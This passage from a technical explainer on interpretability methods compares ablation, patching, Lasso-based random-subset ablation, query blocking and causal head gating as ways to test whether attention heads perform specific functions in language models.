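Heads that matter for everything the model does would consistently score high, so a stable ranking doesn't show that a head performs a particular function. To show that, researchers have to intervene on the head. The table lists four ways to do this, roughly from least to most specific.

| Test | What a pass rules out | What may still be true |
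|---|---|---|
| Ablate the heads, then ablate the same number of random heads from the same layers | Any damage of this size would have had the same effect | The heads matter for everything the model does |
| Patch the heads' outputs into a context that lacks the behaviour | The model merely breaks when the heads are missing | The outputs carry something broader than the function |
| Measure unrelated abilities during the same ablation | The heads matter for everything | The heads do something else that the task needs, such as handling long texts |
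| Block the head's access to the tokens it is said to read | The head matters for reasons unrelated to those tokens | The head uses the tokens in a different way than claimed |

Because other heads can compensate, failing the ablation test doesn't settle the matter.

### Scoring what a head writes

Gema and colleagues designed their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), for questions whose answers a model can't simply copy from a text. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a fact hidden in the text and raise the logit of "Yuki", the name that answers the question. Wu and colleagues' retrieval score misses such a head because it requires the attended token to match the generated one.

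LOCOS starts with the amount that the head adds to the answer's logit from each position j in the text:

φ(j) = a(i, j) · u(y) · O v(j)

Here a(i, j) is the attention weight, O v(j) is what the head writes when it attends fully to position j, and u(y) is the row of the model's final matrix that produces the logit of the answer token y. If the hidden fact has n tokens and the whole text has N, the score is

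LOCOS = Σ φ(j) inside the fact − n/(N − n) · Σ φ(j) outside it

averaged over the answer tokens that the model gets right. The fraction scales the second sum down to a stretch of text as long as the fact.

In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, a 12-token fact sits in a text of 3,000 tokens. A head adds 4.7 to the answer's logit from the fact and 58.3 from everything else. Scaling 58.3 to 12 tokens gives 0.23, and subtracting that from 4.7 gives a score of 4.47. Most of the head's contribution comes from outside the fact, but the fact contributes far more per token.

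LOCOS follows only the direct path, in which the head's output goes straight to the final matrix, and it ignores the rescaling before that matrix. Along this path, the gradient of the loss with respect to what the head writes is

−[1 − p(y)] u(y) + Σ p(v) u(v), summed over the other tokens v

LOCOS keeps only the direction u(y). In the earlier notation for the signed score, the sum of φ(j) over all positions is the direct part of c(y), where c(y) is the head's effect on the answer's logit. LOCOS leaves out the confidence factor 1 − p(y) and r(y), the head's average effect on the competing tokens.

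The two terms of the gradient have equal total weight, because the probabilities of the other tokens also add up to 1 − p(y), although Gema and colleagues call the first term dominant. If the competing tokens are other names, a head that raises every name equally when it reads the fact gets a high LOCOS score and a signed score near zero. LOCOS contrasts positions in the text, which doesn't replace a contrast between answers.

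### Ablation against random heads

Ablating LOCOS's top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answers, from 0.401 to zero. The 800 test questions had not been used to score the heads. Ablating the 50 heads chosen by the strongest baseline, Wu and colleagues' score, lowered ROUGE-L only to 0.292. When Gema and colleagues ablated random heads, ROUGE-L was between 0.358 and 0.402, depending on the number of heads.

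One version of LOCOS scores heads using only their attention weights and ignores what they write. Ablating its top 50 heads left a ROUGE-L of 0.148, so about half of LOCOS's advantage over the baseline in this model comes from contrasting positions. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating the attention-only version's top 20 heads left a ROUGE-L of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS's top 20.

The random heads came from the whole model, so the comparison doesn't control for layer. In Qwen3-8B, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads that share keys and values are all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. If the top 50 heads are also in these six layers, ablating them disables about a quarter of the heads there, whereas a random set of 50 would include only about eight heads from these layers. Ablating 50 random heads from the same layers would show whether losing that many late heads is harmful in itself.

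The other control was the earlier finding that ablating the heads with the most negative scores does little harm. But some of these heads may lower the answer's logit when they read the fact, and ablating those shouldn't hurt. The control would be more convincing if it included only heads that raise the answer's logit overall.

The ablation also tests the 50 heads as a group. When Gema and colleagues patched heads one at a time in Qwen3-8B, only two of the ten heads with the largest effects were among LOCOS's top ten. They therefore describe the selected heads as collectively important and don't claim that each one is essential.

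### Restoring the behaviour in another context

Researchers often use function vectors to test whether heads can restore a behaviour. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes these vectors as compact representations of a task, taken from specific heads, that can make a model perform the task without examples in the prompt. To build one, researchers average the selected heads' outputs over prompts for a task, such as giving a word's opposite. They then insert the averages while the model processes a prompt containing only the word.

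Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, compared two ways of choosing the heads. In the first, they intervened on the model by patching each head's average output into a prompt with an uninformative instruction, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The second used layer-wise relevance propagation, which multiplies activations by modified gradients. For each head, they added up the positive relevance of its attention to the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". They kept the top 20 heads from each method and tested them on 47 tasks in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

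When Pham and colleagues used one set of heads for all tasks, the gradient-selected heads steered every model better, raising accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. Translation and capitalisation worked to a meaningful extent only with these heads. When they chose a separate set for each task, the two methods did about equally well. So the advantage seems to come from how well the scores combine across tasks, and doesn't show that gradients find better heads for any one task.

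The two methods also differ in more than their use of gradients. The gradient method used task-defining words that Pham and colleagues had marked by hand, and the patching method didn't have this information. The gradient method also used modified gradients, which were halved, for example, at multiplications. So the result doesn't show how the ordinary importance score would perform. The gradient method did process 337 to 803 times as many samples per minute as the patching method.

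Gradient-based scores can select nearly the same heads as direct patching when both methods address the same intervention. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ran patches directly and also estimated their effects with ordinary attribution patching. In Llama-3.1-70B, the two resulting lists of 20 function-vector heads overlapped by 95%, and the estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.98. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.60, probably because most heads have tiny effects, so small errors easily change their order.

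In the study by Pham and colleagues, by contrast, the two methods chose mostly different heads, and both sets worked on separate tasks. Restoring a behaviour shows that a set of heads is sufficient in that context, but a different set may be too. How the researchers insert the outputs also matters. Putting each head's average output back in its original place raised accuracy by up to 16 points compared with adding the sum of the averages at a single layer.

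A successful transfer also doesn't show that a head represents the task in a general way. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found almost no overlap between the 20 heads with the largest patching effects and the 20 whose outputs represent a concept most similarly across prompt formats. Patching outputs from open-ended questions into multiple-choice questions still identified the same high-effect heads. So a head's output can trigger a task in a new format even if the head is not among those that encode the concept most consistently.

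### Sparing unrelated abilities

Gema and colleagues tested the same ablated models on questions that don't require searching a text: which country a city is in, popular facts such as the name of Jesus's mother, and sums such as 47 + 23. Accuracy stayed near its original level. The models therefore don't need the selected heads for every kind of answer, and they could still use numbers from their prompts, since they could still do the sums.

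But the control questions are short, while the retrieval texts have 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so a head that the model needs for any long text would also pass this test. On two other long-text benchmarks, ablating the 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20. These drops could occur whether the heads perform retrieval or are needed for any long text. Putting the same sums and factual questions after the long texts would help to distinguish these explanations. Ablating the heads also impaired literal copying of facts in five of six models, so "non-literal retrieval heads" would be too narrow a name.

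Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used the sparing of other abilities as part of their definition of a task-specific head. Their method needs no gradients. They zero random subsets of heads, measure the model's accuracy each time, and fit

accuracy = β₀ + Σ x(h) over the ablated heads h + error

where x(h) is the estimated effect of removing head h. They use Lasso regression, which pushes small effects to zero. If only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up, this takes far fewer runs than there are heads.

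For mathematical word problems in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, they compared the top five heads from three methods:

| Method | Model evaluations | Change in accuracy on word problems | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the most damaging head, then repeat four times | 5,120 | −55.4 points | −1.3 points |
| Test each head once | 1,024 | −47.9 | −2.4 |
| Random subsets, balanced across heads | 100 | −48.4 | −1.1 |

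The random-subset method produced an average fall of 40.6 points over three random seeds. The heads also affected a separate arithmetic test, where accuracy fell by 60.2 points. That test is multiple-choice, as are most of the general benchmarks, so the heads can't just be ones that the model needs to write long answers. The results for code leave that possibility open, because both code tests require the model to write programs.

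Bair and colleagues also found what they call universal heads. Removing one of them, L1H29, lowered accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks. The model began to repeat sentences and, on one code test, returned the same function whatever the question. A ranking based on mathematics alone would put this head near the top. Bair and colleagues removed universal heads from their lists before measuring the effects, which partly explains the small losses on the general benchmarks.

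Each evaluation in the search runs the model on 100 questions, so even 100 evaluations take much more computation than a gradient score for the same questions. The advantage of the search is that it measures the accuracy of complete answers, which has no usable gradient. It is less reliable at identifying the top heads. With 100 evaluations, it recovered on average a third of the top five heads found by testing each head once, and with 300 it recovered about half. Two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for most of the loss on word problems, so the other three heads in the top five are harder to identify.

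Bair and colleagues also tried keeping the task-specific heads and removing most of the others. The model performed poorly, so these heads can't perform the task alone, although they are necessary for it.

### Blocking what the head reads

A head that retrieves a fact should stop helping when it can't attend to that fact. The LOCOS ablation partly tests this, because it changes where the heads attend but not their values or output matrices. Gema and colleagues replaced each selected head's query with its average query, so the head could no longer select tokens based on the question.

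They describe the resulting attention as approximately uniform. But a fixed query can still match some keys better than others, so the head may keep favouring certain tokens. According to their notes, the code sets the queries to zero, which would make the attention exactly uniform. In both cases, the intervention disrupts the head's access to the whole text. To show that the hidden fact specifically matters, one would block attention to that fact alone and compare the effect with that of blocking an equally long passage elsewhere.

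Keys can be tested separately from queries. In prompts that teach a task by example, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) swapped the keys of clear and ambiguous examples in both directions while keeping everything else fixed. Keys from clear examples matched the last token's query better and attracted more attention. Disrupting these keys brought back a general preference for certain positions, such as recent tokens. Swapping in both directions makes it less likely that the effect comes from one particular example or from the disturbance itself.

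The two mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B would suit a similar test. Bair and colleagues note that earlier work found that L16H21 attends to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. If each head passes on the number it attends to, blocking L16H21's attention to the first number should harm the answer more than blocking its attention to the second, and the reverse should hold for L15H13.

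### Adjusting all the gates together

These tests can give different results depending on which other heads are active. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, address this by adjusting the gates on all heads together. They leave the model's weights unchanged and look for gate values between 0 and 1 that minimise the loss on a task. From that starting point, they fit the gates twice more, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. The two results determine each head's label:

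| Label | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

When the fit pushes a gate towards 0, only the loss can keep it high, so a high value in that case suggests that the task needs the head.

The labels can disagree with the signed score, which changes one gate at a time in the intact model. Suppose two heads can each supply the answer, and the loss depends on their gates as

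L = 2(1 − ξ₁)(1 − ξ₂)

With both gates at 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to each is zero, so both heads score zero. Removing either head leaves the loss at 0, and removing both raises it to 2. When the joint fit pushes the gates towards 0, it turns off one head and keeps the other, which it labels facilitating. Which head it keeps may depend on the starting values.

The random-subset method of Bair and colleagues would also detect these heads. If each head is removed independently in a tenth of the runs, removing one raises the average loss by 0.2, because the other is sometimes missing too.

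The disagreement can also go the other way, when a head only corrects another head's error. Suppose the loss is (2ξ₁ − ξ₂)², so the second head partly cancels the first. In the intact model the loss is 1 and the derivative for the second head is −2, so strengthening that head would help. Removing it alone raises the loss to 4, but removing both heads lowers the loss to 0, so the joint fit labels the second head irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the derivative measures the head's role in the intact model, while the label shows whether some version of the model can do without it.

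Nam and colleagues found that such dependence is common. They fitted four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, common sense and syntax tasks, using ten random seeds for each. Across the tasks, 84% of heads were labelled facilitating or interfering in at least one seed's fit. On syntax, at most 1.5% of heads were labelled facilitating with every seed, compared with 18% to 38% on mathematics. A label from a single fit is therefore weak evidence of a head's fixed role, especially on syntax.

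They also compared the labels with activation patching and found that heads identified by patching for function vectors or abstract rules had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. They used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, so the comparison shows only that these heads belong to some set of heads that can do the task.

### Separating two ways of giving a task

The contrastive version of causal head gating looks for gates that preserve one ability and destroy another. It minimises

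loss on the task to retain − loss on the task to forget

along with the push towards 0. Without the push, the derivative for one gate in the intact model is the head's signed score on the first task minus its signed score on the second. This makes it a signed contrast between tasks, although the fit then moves all the gates far from their starting values.

Nam and colleagues fitted the gates to separate two prompt formats, one with ten worked examples and the other with a written instruction and one example. They used six simple word tasks, such as antonyms and English-to-French translation, holding out each in turn for testing and fitting the gates on the other five. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on the held-out task collapsed in the format the gates were fitted to forget. In the format they were fitted to retain, accuracy held up on three of the six tasks when that format was instructions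 and on four when it was examples.

The separation can be uneven, as it was for forming plurals. With gates fitted to retain examples, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. With gates fitted to retain instructions, accuracy fell to 0% with examples, but also to 21% with instructions. Nam and colleagues suggest that the heads that carry out a task may overlap with those that work out what the task is.

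Testing on a held-out task shows that the gates didn't just suppress particular words. But the fit rewards any damage to the model's performance in the ten-example format, so the gates may have disrupted its handling of the repeated question-and-answer layout instead of its ability to infer a task from examples. Adding the written instruction to the ten examples would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model has lost only the ability to infer the task, the instruction should restore much of its accuracy, but if the layout itself causes the failure, accuracy should stay near zero.
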